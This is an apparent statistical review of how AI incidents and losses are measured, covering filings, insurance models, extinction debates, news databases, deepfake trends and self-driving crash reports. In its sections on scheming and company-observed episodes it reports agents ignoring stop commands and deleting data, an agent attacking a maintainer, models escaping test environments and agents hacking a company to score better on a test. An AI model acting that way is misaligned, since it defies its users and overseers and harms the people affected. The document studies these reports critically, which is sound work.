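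Companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so their filings are not a random sample of losses. A loss that would ruin a start-up may be trivial to a very large company, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for more than three-quarters of the 307 incidents. Companies made a substantial disclosure for two of the 42 most severe incidents and five of the other 265. Severity made no detectable difference to disclosure, but a test with only seven disclosures could easily miss a real effect.

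*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found the same lack of reporting in a larger sample. Of 1,901 incidents from three databases, the companies involved reported fewer than 2%. Company filings were more likely to mention the relevant type of risk when the harm tends to fall on the company itself. They covered it for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or democracy. Better company accounts would therefore still leave out much of the harm to other people.

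Insurers don't have the missing figures ready either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that don't mention AI. An insurer can pay for an AI failure under an ordinary liability policy without recording it as an AI failure.

### Are the largest losses growing?

Trout and colleagues, a group from insurers, universities and AI companies, argue that the worst losses from a single incident are rising, even though incidents per unit of use seem to be falling. They call this a sign of "thickening tails". Their evidence is a series of cases:

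- In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline later had to honour the discount.
- In 2025, the story was a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, which says that false claims in Google's AI search results cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.
- By 2026, a growing number of families had filed wrongful-death suits, each of which could settle for millions or tens of millions.

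These cases don't establish a trend. Trout and colleagues chose them to illustrate a point, and other cases would give a different picture. Zillow's loss in 2021 and the fatal Tesla and Uber crashes in 2016 and 2018 all came before the Air Canada case. Those systems weren't chatbots, so the argument may still hold for chatbots. But even among the chatbot cases, the later amounts are what plaintiffs claim or might receive, while Air Canada's is what a tribunal ordered it to pay.

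A growing number of incidents also tends to raise the largest loss on record, even if the distribution of losses stays the same. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, which would mean about four times as many in 2025 as in 2023. Quadrupling the number of losses typically makes the largest one four times as large if the tail exponent is 1, and about seven times as large if it is 0.7.

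Trout and colleagues' stronger argument is that a single failure can do more damage as companies let AI agents handle money, software and equipment. They also cite research suggesting that the agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability. These are good reasons to expect larger losses, but not measurements of them. The report concludes, with suitable caution, that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if people make little effort to control the worst risks.

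### What a valid fit would require

A tail fit doesn't need every incident, or even a measure of exposure. If a database missed nine in ten incidents at random, the exponent would stay the same and only its margin of error would grow. The fit does need data that meet several conditions:

- Every incident above the threshold needs a size in one unit, such as deaths or dollars. Amounts paid and amounts claimed in court shouldn't share a list.
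- The reporting probability must not depend on size, or the analyst must know how it does. If an incident ten times larger is twice as likely to enter the database, a true tail exponent of 1.2 will look like 0.9, and a finite mean will look infinite.
- Somebody has to decide in advance what counts as one incident, and keep statistics about whole populations out of the list.
- The incidents should be of a similar kind, because payouts for wrongful deaths and losses from software failures may have quite different tails.
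- The usual minimum of about 50 incidents above the threshold gives a standard error of about 14% of the exponent, enough to tell 0.7 from 1 but not 0.9 from 1.1.
- The result should survive a comparison with the lognormal, resampling, and the removal of the largest incident.

Financial losses are a more promising measure of severity than deaths. Deaths would be the easiest to check, but most fatal chatbot and self-driving cases involve only one or two, which leaves almost no range of sizes to fit a distribution to. Insurers could use a language model to search their claims for AI failures, as Henderson and colleagues did for cyber incidents, and include claims under policies that never mention AI. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool such records in a shared database, which would give researchers losses that someone had verified and paid.

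## Models and expert judgement about larger AI losses

No AI failure on record has caused losses on the scale of Chernobyl or a world war. Insurers and governments still have to decide how much to prepare for one, so researchers use mathematical models, hypothetical scenarios and forecasts. These methods can show what follows from a belief about AI disasters, but they provide little evidence that the belief is true.

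### A threshold model

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that stays safe until a quantity called the control parameter crosses a threshold, then jumps to a harmful state. The control parameter could be the computing power used in training, the system's autonomy or the strength of an attack on it. It fluctuates at random, so it occasionally crosses the threshold.

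Let c be the control parameter and c₀ its critical value. Below c₀ the damage Y is zero. Above it, Perrier allows two possibilities:

**Damage explodes at the threshold: Y = k(c − c₀)^(−mp)**

**Damage grows beyond the threshold: Y = k(c − c₀)^(mp)**

Here m describes how strongly the system's state responds to the control parameter, p describes how fast damage rises with that state, and k is a constant.

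Perrier derives a heavy tail from both, but only the first produces one without further assumptions. If damage explodes at the threshold, the worst disasters happen when c lands just above it. The chance of landing within a small distance is proportional to that distance, so

**P(Y > y) ≈ constant × y^(−1/(mp))**

This is a power law with tail exponent ζ = 1/(mp), even if c follows a bell curve. When mp is 1, a disaster ten times as large requires c to land ten times closer to the threshold, which is a tenth as likely.

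In the second version, larger disasters require c to go further past the threshold:

**P(Y > y) = P(c > c₀ + (y/k)^(1/(mp)))**

In this version, damage follows a power law only if the control parameter does, so an analyst who uses it has to assume a power law for that parameter.

Perrier's theorem mixes the two versions. It assumes that the distance from the threshold shrinks as damage grows, but in its final formula the distance grows with damage. Perrier also suggests matching the shape parameter ξ to 1/(mp), but in the first version 1/(mp) is the tail exponent, which is the reciprocal of ξ. If mp is ½, this mistake turns a tail exponent of 2, which gives a finite mean, into one of ½, which gives an infinite mean.

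The basic idea holds despite these errors. If a system does no damage below its threshold, years of safe operation provide little evidence of how bad the first crossing would be. The "dragon kings" among nuclear accidents raise a similar concern. Perrier recommends monitoring the control parameter and keeping it well below the critical value, which is sensible if engineers can find such a parameter. But Perrier doesn't identify one for any real AI system, and the paper contains no data.

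### Borrowing losses from another technology

A warehouse that replaces an older machine with an AI robot has no history of the robot's failures, but it does have a history of the machine's. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes using the older record as a "lookalike distribution" and mixing in a small chance ε (epsilon) of extreme failure:

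**F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_known(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)**

Each F is the probability that a loss or delay is at most t. Experts choose ε and the tail of the extreme failures, then revise both as the robot's own record grows.

Perrier tried this on an imaginary delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. AI cut the usual picking time from 10 units to 8 but added a 2% chance of a drastic delay. Perrier simulated the business in two ways. One used a copula, which links random quantities so they tend to rise and fall together. The other used a Markov chain, which moves the business between normal operation, minor failure and major failure with set probabilities. In the results below, value at risk is the level the total stays under in 95% of runs, and expected shortfall is the average total in the worst 5% of runs.

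| | Average | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula, no AI | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula, AI at every stage | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain, no AI | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain, AI at every stage | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

In the copula version, AI lowers the value at risk by more than a quarter but raises the expected shortfall by a quarter. Drastic picking delays occur in only 2% of runs, so value at risk, which ignores the worst 5%, can miss them. A company that ignored its worst 5% of working days when judging its AI could miss them too. In the Markov version, AI makes all three measures worse.

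None of this is evidence that AI has a heavier tail, because Perrier put the extreme failures in. Some of the choices look wrong. The supposedly extreme forecasting errors average 3.7 percentage points, while the ordinary ones are typically about 8. The copula totals also appear to add forecasting errors, measured in per cent, to picking and delivery times.

Companies could replace some of these guesses with data. About 3,000 tasks without a drastic failure would be good evidence that ε is below one in 1,000. Measuring the tail of the extreme failures would take many more tasks. If these failures happen once in 1,000 tasks, a company would need to run about 50,000 tasks to collect the usual minimum of 50.

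### Pricing imaginary disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating losses from AI in a similar way to a US terrorism insurance programme, in which the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One such request described a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. For AI, one team would write a detailed scenario, such as a terrorist using an AI model to help make a nerve agent, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The organisers would combine these estimates with those for real events, publish the result and repeat the process with a new scenario.

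To add up the losses, Carpenter and colleagues use the compound Poisson model, a standard tool in insurance:

**total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N**

**expected loss per year = λ × average Z**

N is the number of disasters so far, and each Z is the size of one disaster. Disasters arrive independently at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per year. If an analyst who studied only past events would have thought of a fraction π of the imagined risk anyway, that analyst underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × average Z.

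This result depends on the underwriters being right on average. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that frightened writers or underwriters could exaggerate a risk, but experience would be slow to correct their estimates. Suppose underwriters give a $200 billion disaster a one in 1,000 chance per year, which adds $200 million to the expected annual loss. If the true chance is one in 100, it should add $2 billion. A decade without the disaster is 99% likely in the first case and 90% likely in the second, so it would hardly help show which chance is correct.

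The model also assumes that the average loss is finite and that losses have a moment-generating function, a formula from which one can derive statistics such as the mean and variance. A power law without an upper limit has no such function, so the method can't show whether AI losses follow one. Setting a maximum loss would solve the mathematical problem, but the maximum would be another guess.

The scenarios may be more useful than the total. A detailed account of how a disaster might unfold can show where someone could stop it, even if nobody knows its probability.

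### One defect, many harms

The compound Poisson model treats disasters as independent. Even small AI incidents may not be independent, because many companies build on the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for more than 80% of deployments. In 2025, a single decision by OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable for a great many people at once. OpenAI reversed the change a week later, after people found that the model flattered users and reinforced their delusions.

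Buying from several vendors doesn't always reduce risk. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes that two vendors' services may run on the same underlying model, so switching between them may leave the risk unchanged. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), individual firms can't see this shared dependence, and the UK's Financial Policy Committee has identified it as a possible threat to the financial system.

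Insurance normally works because independent losses average out over many customers. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show how a shared failure prevents this. Let q be the chance of a shared failure in a given year, I the expected loss per customer in a year without one, and S the expected loss in a year with one. As the number of customers grows,

**variance of the average loss → q(1 − q)(S − I)²**

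Suppose q is 1%, I is $1,000 and S is $101,000. The expected loss is $2,000 per customer, but the standard deviation of the average loss is still at least about $9,950 with a million customers.

Shared defects also undermine tests of whether incidents are becoming rarer, because they make incidents cluster. If each defect caused four incidents, the fall from 36 incidents to 20 in the earlier example is a fall from nine defects to five. The likelihood-ratio statistic then drops from 4.64 to 1.16, which is too low to show improvement.

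If one defect harms 1,000 companies, a database can record it as one large incident, which makes severity look heavy-tailed, or as 1,000 small ones, which hides the heavy tail and makes the incident count jump.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They set aside the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how similar the remaining behaviour was. For N models with average correlation ρ (rho) and individual variance σ²,

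**variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²**

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many were added, so diversification could remove only about half of it. More capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no detectable difference. The evidence is limited because Ross and colleagues compared only seven models, in 21 pairs. But if the pattern holds, spreading work across providers offers less protection than it seems to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that separately developed models may share weaknesses.

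Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that more AI traders brought prices closer to the true value. But when every trader received commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and was instructed to trade on a lower estimate, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline.

Some features of the market limit shared failures. Trout and colleagues say that most developers keep a backup model from another provider, and that providers fix flaws quickly. They know of no major loss from a vulnerability common to all AI agents. But insurance policies now often exclude failures at model providers, so even a complete record of paid claims could leave out the largest shared losses.

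### From smaller catastrophes to extinction

In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (Dickens, 2024), Vasco Grilo and Michael Dickens debated whether the odds of smaller catastrophes limit how likely human extinction can be. Dickens had roughly estimated a 30% chance that AI causes extinction and perhaps a 20% chance that superintelligent AI arrives within ten years. Grilo multiplied these to get a 6% chance of extinction within about a decade.

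Grilo then applied a tail exponent of 1.60, taken from research on war deaths, which makes a catastrophe ten times as large about 40 times rarer. If there were a 6% chance that everyone dies, the chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies would be 239%. Grilo argued that the 6% must be much too high, because that is impossible.

But 1.60 seems to be a density exponent rather than a tail exponent. It matches the average in *How bad could a war get?*, an informal review of six papers and a book, whose formula uses a density exponent. The tail exponent is one lower, at 0.60, which is close to Clauset's 0.53. A catastrophe ten times as large is then only four times rarer, so the 6% implies an alarming but possible 24% chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies.

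Dickens objected to the power law itself, arguing that superintelligent AI would kill either everyone or no one. On this view, power laws may suit a mixture of different events, such as wars, but not a single process with only two outcomes. Dickens estimated a roughly one in 1,000 chance that an AI catastrophe would kill about a tenth of humanity within ten years. Such a catastrophe could happen, for instance, if a country gave an AI control of its nuclear weapons.

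Grilo's argument works only if the same process produces both partial catastrophes and extinction, and if the exponent for wars also applies to AI. Neither has been established. Grilo replied that a power law probably overstates the risk of extinction, because the curve has to reach zero once everyone is dead. Grilo's *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* finds that the tail of annual conflict deaths drops sharply above about 0.1% of the world's population. A similar drop for AI could restore the contradiction. But few years of war have been that deadly, and limits on how many people an army can kill may not apply to a superintelligent AI.

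Dickens's argument requires that AI outcomes almost never fall between harmlessness and extinction. That is hard to accept for AI in general, because an attack could fail partway or a less capable system could cause a smaller disaster. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the chance of a recoverable catastrophe related to human-level AI at 14.3%, and of an unrecoverable one at 11.7%. Even where humans lose control of the AI, it estimates that more than a third of catastrophes would be recoverable. These numbers are also judgements, so they show only that other people who take the risk seriously expect partial disasters.

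Dickens's strongest point is that a model considered unlikely can still account for most of the estimated risk. Grilo fitted a power law to forecasts of smaller AI catastrophes and estimated a 0.004% chance of extinction from an AI malfunction before 2100. Suppose someone is 99% confident in that model and gives the remaining 1% to a model in which the chance is 30%. Their overall estimate should be about 0.3%, nearly all of it from the second model. The power law therefore can't justify a tiny estimate without strong reasons to reject the all-or-nothing view. The all-or-nothing view doesn't justify 6% either, because that figure still depends on Dickens's two rough guesses.

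Larger groups of forecasters also disagree. In a tournament on existential risk, the median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters, people with a strong record on other forecasting questions. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) found that seven of 163 forecasters gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, which, taken literally, no evidence could raise.

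### Which inputs are measured

| Method | Measured | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold model | Nothing yet | The control parameter, its critical value and how damage responds |
| Lookalike distribution | Losses from the older technology, where records exist | The chance and size of extreme AI failures, and how failures spread between stages |
| Scenarios and underwriting | The number and cost of past events | The probability and cost of imagined ones |
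| Shared-failure model | Providers' market shares and the similarity of models in tests | The chance of a harmful shared defect and the loss it would cause |
| Grilo's extrapolation | The exponent for war deaths | That it applies to AI and continues up to extinction |
| Dickens's reply | Nothing | The 20%, the 30% and the absence of partial outcomes |

Researchers could soon measure some of the inputs that are now estimated by expert judgement. They could use providers' records of faulty updates to measure how often a defect reaches many customers at once, and they can already use outages to measure how quickly those customers switch to a backup. The resulting losses are harder to estimate because, as Xu and colleagues note, there is no history of settled insurance claims for AI agents yet. Even a complete record of today's incidents might not help with estimates for superintelligent AI,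 since it is disputed whether small disasters reveal anything about the largest one (Grilo and Dickens disagree on this).

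## Counts of AI incidents in news-based databases

People who argue about whether AI is becoming safer usually cite the number of incidents per year. Stanford University's AI Index reported 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for 2024, after growth of about 50% a year since 2022. The 2025 total passed 233 by October.

The editors have since been adding incidents faster. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 covers 101 new incidents, and Atherton's next covers 108. The table also includes the two later batches.

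| When the editors added them | New incidents | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |

In the year to July 2026 the editors added 466 incidents, twice the total for 2024. But this table counts incidents by the date an editor added them, whereas yearly totals normally use the date they happened, and the two counts can differ greatly.

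### A forecast from the yearly totals

A team at an AI forecasting hackathon used the AIID to predict that yearly incidents would rise 6- to 11-fold by 2030. Their model is a Poisson regression in which the expected number of incidents grows by a constant factor each year, except that the factor changes once, in 2021. The team ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to get a range.

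The team placed the bend at 2021 because they saw the counts climb faster from about that year, so the bend isn't a finding. A 6- to 11-fold rise over five years is growth of 43% to 62% a year, so the forecast mostly extends the growth of 2022 to 2024. The team also used earlier data to predict 2022, 2023 and 2024. The model did much better than a simple average of recent years for 2024, when counts surged, but it didn't beat that average every year.

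The team acknowledges that it is forecasting recorded incidents. It also notes that one person compiled about half of the reports, so the 2030 total will depend partly on how many editors the database has by then.

Different methods can give very different forecasts from the same data. Abraham and colleagues applied three standard forecasting methods to deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and got average forecasts of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

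### Reporting delay

Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 gives dates for 144 of its 148 incidents. Only 56 of those 144 happened in those three months. Another 35 happened earlier in 2026, 41 in 2025, and 12 between 2020 and 2024.

A chart of incidents by date, drawn at the end of April 2026, would have omitted at least 41 incidents from 2025. Comparing the latest year with the one before tends to understate growth or show a decline that later disappears.

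Counting by filing date avoids this problem but can make incidents that were spread out over time look like a sudden surge. For example, incidents 1487 to 1491 are five violent cases reportedly linked to ChatGPT use, in Florida, Finland, Israel and Maine. They happened over 14 months, but the editors filed them one after another.

The choice of date can reverse a trend. When Abraham and colleagues counted the AIID's self-driving incidents by when they happened, the expected number rose by 44% every 37 months, but when they counted by report date, the trend was downward.

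Epidemiologists correct for reporting delays with a method called nowcasting. If only a fifth of a month's cases are normally reported by this point, they multiply that month's count by five. Abraham and colleagues did this for the last four months of their deepfake data, because 97.7% of deepfake incidents since 2021 were reported within four months. The median delay was one day.

A one-day delay seems to measure how quickly journalists covered an event, not how quickly an editor filed it. In the May to July 2026 batch, 11 of the 26 dated incidents in the scams and impersonation group happened before 2026, so they took at least four months to enter the database. Most of that group involves deepfakes or cloned voices. The correction is probably too small, which would make the end of the deepfake series too low.

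### Attention, editors and copycats

Changes in press attention can create or hide a trend by making incidents more or less likely to be reported. The database can also increase the press attention it depends on. Abraham and colleagues report that an AIID blog post in early 2026 called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline about a "study" that had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale.

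One possible correction is to divide incidents by all news about AI. The OECD (2025) notes on its monitor's website that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of AI news. The falling share is weak evidence that safety is improving, because a large increase in stories about new products and investments would lower it even if harm was increasing.

Editors' choices can change the result of a statistical test. A likelihood-ratio test comparing the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 with the 318 added over the previous three quarters gives an LR of 10.8, far above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the pace seems to have increased. Without the fifteen incidents from one editor's search on Kosovo, LR drops to 4.7. If the counts also have twice the variance expected of independent events, it drops to 2.3, which is no longer significant. The earlier quarters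 have clusters of their own, so these figures don't measure the true pace.

A search like this can also hide a trend, because an editor working through old stories from Kosovo has less time for new ones from elsewhere.

Other clusters may reflect how incidents occur rather than how editors record them. In January and April 2026, scammers used AI-generated images of missing dogs to ask two Florida families for vet payments. If the second scammer copied the first, both families still suffered a real harm, but the two incidents aren't independent. Treating a wave of copies as one event would correct the test for this dependence, but it would also hide real growth in harm.

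Analysts often have trouble telling which kind of cluster they are looking at. In March 2026, delivery robots from two different companies crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart. The timing could be a coincidence, or the first crash could have made the second worth reporting.

### A change point for deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for several of these problems at once. They studied 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID from March 2017 to September 2025, and modelled the number expected each month:

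**log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × search interest + log(exposure)**

Here t is time, and search interest is how often people looked up "deepfake" on Google. The model is a negative binomial regression, which resembles a Poisson regression but allows for overdispersion.

Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They added up the stars, a kind of public bookmark, that users gave to eight programs for swapping faces or cloning voices. They halved each star's weight every 24 months because old tools fall out of use.

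An increase of one standard deviation in search interest was associated with 88% more incidents, but the p-value was 0.12, so this could be chance. Famous incidents, such as the Taylor Swift deepfakes of January 2024, also increase searches, so adjusting for search interest may remove some of the harm from the estimate along with the effect of publicity.

For each month, Abraham and colleagues took the logarithm of actual incidents divided by expected incidents. They then used PELT to find dates when this excess changed. With a penalty of 3, they found two changes, in July 2020 and March 2022. After the second change, the excess stayed higher for the remaining 43 months, which they interpret as a lasting shift to a more dangerous state.

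With a penalty of 1, PELT divided the same series into five periods:

| Period | Recorded incidents per month | Average excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 to June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 to September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023 to January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February to September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

In this version, the big jump comes in January 2023, and the excess for most of 2022 is no higher than it was before 2020. Dating the change to March 2022 may group ten ordinary months with the much worse ones that followed. Abraham and colleagues attribute the March 2022 change to the release of easy face-swapping tools, including Roop. But in their list of tools, they credit Roop with an explosion of interest in 2023, which fits a jump in January 2023 better.

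They also set the model's allowance for overdispersion at 1.5, although 0.5 fitted the data better, because low values left too little variation for PELT to detect changes. Choosing a setting because it helps a method find changes is risky, but they report that the shift from low to high also appears at 0.5.

The study's evidence on policy is much weaker. Abraham and colleagues compared the three months before and after each of 22 policies and other interventions. They found a significant fall in the excess after TikTok updated its rules in August 2020, and concluded that early action by platforms can work. The AIID was then gaining only 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so an average six-month window contained one or two. Using the same method, Abraham and colleagues also found a significant rise after Facebook launched a competition to improve deepfake detection.

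### Does the result depend on GitHub stars?

GitHub stars are a poor measure of use, because a star counts the same whether the person never runs the program or makes a thousand videos with it. The index also leaves out commercial apps and online services, which need no programming skill.

Abraham and colleagues tested the index by changing how quickly stars lose their weight. The main change moved to February 2022 with a half-life of 6 or 12 months. It moved to September 2021 with a half-life of 24 months, even though the main analysis also used 24 months and dated the change to March 2022. The excess goes from low to high in every version, but the date of the change ranges from September 2021 to January 2023 across all the analyses.

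The agreement on direction is less reassuring than it seems, because the model already includes a flexible trend over time. Suppose that the real use of deepfake tools doubled every year relative to the number of stars. That extra growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the b₁ term would cancel it exactly, and the expected number of incidents for each month would not change. PELT would then run on the same data and detect the same changes.

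The method would give the same date whether use had grown tenfold or ten-thousandfold, as long as the extra growth was steady. It therefore can't show whether each use of a deepfake tool became more likely to cause an incident, only that recorded incidents rose more abruptly than a smooth curve would predict. A sudden jump in use could explain that rise, and the release of an easy-to-use tool is likely to cause such a jump.

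The same confusion affects the most recent period, February to September 2025. The excess was close to zero, which Abraham and colleagues take to mean that incidents per unit of tool availability had returned to baseline. But recorded incidents were more than 50 times as frequent as in 2017–2020, and the exposure index can't have grown more than tenfold because it runs from 10 to 100. Incidents per unit of the index must therefore have been at least five times their 2017–2020 level.

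Monthly user numbers from face-swapping and voice-cloning services would be a better measure of exposure. Even a rough estimate could help if it captured sudden jumps that a smooth trend misses.

### Scheming reported on X

Many failures of AI agents never reach the news. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for them on the social network X. Their study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's users or developers didn't intend. It also counts related behaviour, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

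The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model narrowed these to 183,420, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each from 0 to 9 for how good its evidence was. Of these, 895 posts scored at least 5. Merging duplicates and removing experiments left 698 incidents.

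The count rose 4.9-fold in five months. To check whether people were simply posting more about the subject, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared it with two baselines:

| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

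These checks make it unlikely that general chatter about AI explains the whole rise, but they don't correct for the use of AI agents, which probably grew quickly. Several new coding models came out during those months, along with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the rise could come from more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting or a greater tendency to misbehave.

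The count could also rise because of how posts are scored. A post that makes a claim without evidence scores 2, while one with a clear transcript or screenshot can score 5 or more. Coding agents leave a written log that is easy to screenshot. If more people switched from chatbots to agents, or learned to include screenshots, more posts would pass the threshold even if the systems behaved no worse. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so a small shift in the quality of evidence could change the count a lot.

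Some of the incidents may not be real. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 52 selected posts, and it agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But if it wrongly passed one in 500 of the 183,420 posts, about 367 of the 895 reports would be false, and a test on 52 posts is far too small to detect that error rate. These errors should grow only as fast as the number of posts, however, so they would make the rise look smaller than it was.

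Most of the incidents did little harm. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that one, an agent submitted code to a widely used software library and, when the human maintainer rejected it, published a blog post attacking the maintainer. Some of the more harmful incidents may have been ordinary mistakes. One agent deleted a company's entire production system, including two and a half years of student work, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor understanding could explain such failures as well as scheming could.

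Their method records incidents faster than a news-based database does. One of their incidents involves an OpenClaw agent that kept deleting a user's emails despite commands to stop. The AI Incident Database (AIID) appears to have the same case, dated 23 February 2026, but its editors didn't add it until sometime between May and July.

### A record month, after a quiet one

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now publishes counts of AI loss-of-control incidents from X through its Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that the July count was almost double June's. A Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives the counts as 158 for June, 306 for July and 1,664 for 2026 so far.

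| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

July may have had the most incidents of any calendar month, but its daily rate was no higher than in the 32 days to 12 March. June had unusually few incidents. If the total for 2026 runs to the end of July, the first five months averaged 240 incidents a month, and July was about 27% above that average.

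The apparent trend in these numbers depends on which months are compared. The count fell by nearly half from March to June, then nearly doubled in July, returning to its March level. Comparing March with July also assumes that the Observatory still counts incidents as the original study did.

The Observatory depends on people noticing an incident and posting about it on X. Eastern Eye reports that most of this year's cases came from software developers using AI at work. The count could therefore rise because more developers use agents, or fall because they get used to agents' mistakes and stop posting about them.

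The same events can also add very different numbers of entries to different databases. The OECD's monitor covers all of the July incidents in a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

### Tens of thousands of episodes inside companies

AI companies can see far more incidents than X users or journalists can. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which AI models had done something outside evaluators would consider problematic. For example, models had bypassed safeguards or escaped from closed test environments.

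| Who is looking | What they count | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AIID editors | Incidents in the group for AI agents and cybersecurity, added May to July 2026 | 11 |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Incidents reported on X in June and July 2026 | 464 |
| AI companies and security researchers | Episodes in tests and real use in recent months | Tens of thousands |

These counts differ in what they include as well as in who recorded them. The AIID usually excludes failures that stay in a laboratory. The companies' episodes include failed attempts, and some come from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. According to Mills's sources, most of these episodes aren't known to have caused real-world harm.

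Even a serious episode may add only one incident to a public count. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an effort to do better on a cybersecurity test. The AIID lists this as one incident, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the most severe episode the company had seen.

The companies' total also depends on how many tests they run. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, the same model would produce 1,500 episodes in 100,000 runs and 15,000 in a million. Mills reports that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more.

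A company that tests its models thoroughly will tend to have a higher total of recorded episodes than one that tests little. Companies could avoid this by repeating a fixed set of tests on each new model and publishing the number of episodes per run. That would allow a fair comparison of behaviour in those tests, though a model that recognises a test might behave differently in real use.

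## Self-driving cars: crash reports required by law and miles driven

Self-driving cars are the only field of AI where researchers can check news-based incident counts against crash reports that companies must file by law, and calculate crashes per mile driven.

### News stories and California's collision reports

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and their mileage once a year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collisions with the AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. (They give the overlap as 85 months, although those dates span 74.) The DMV recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the AIID never had more than four incidents in a month.

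The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123. A correlation of 1 would mean that the counts rose and fell in exact proportion, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. At 0.123, one count accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in the other (0.123 squared). News reports often come out some time after a crash, so Abraham and colleagues also compared the counts at lags of up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, and it was still not significant.

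Small counts explain part of the weak correlation. If the DMV recorded an average of nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the AIID captured a random 9% of them, the correlation would be only about 0.46. The observed correlation is 0.123, with a 95% interval of about −0.11 to 0.34 based on 74 months of data, so the AIID seems to track collisions less well than a random sample of that size would.

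Abraham and colleagues next sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is therefore (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7), or 0.062, barely above the 0 expected by chance. The series could not match in 46 of the months, because the AIID had no incidents in those months, which put it in a phase that the DMV series never enters. In the other 39 months the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

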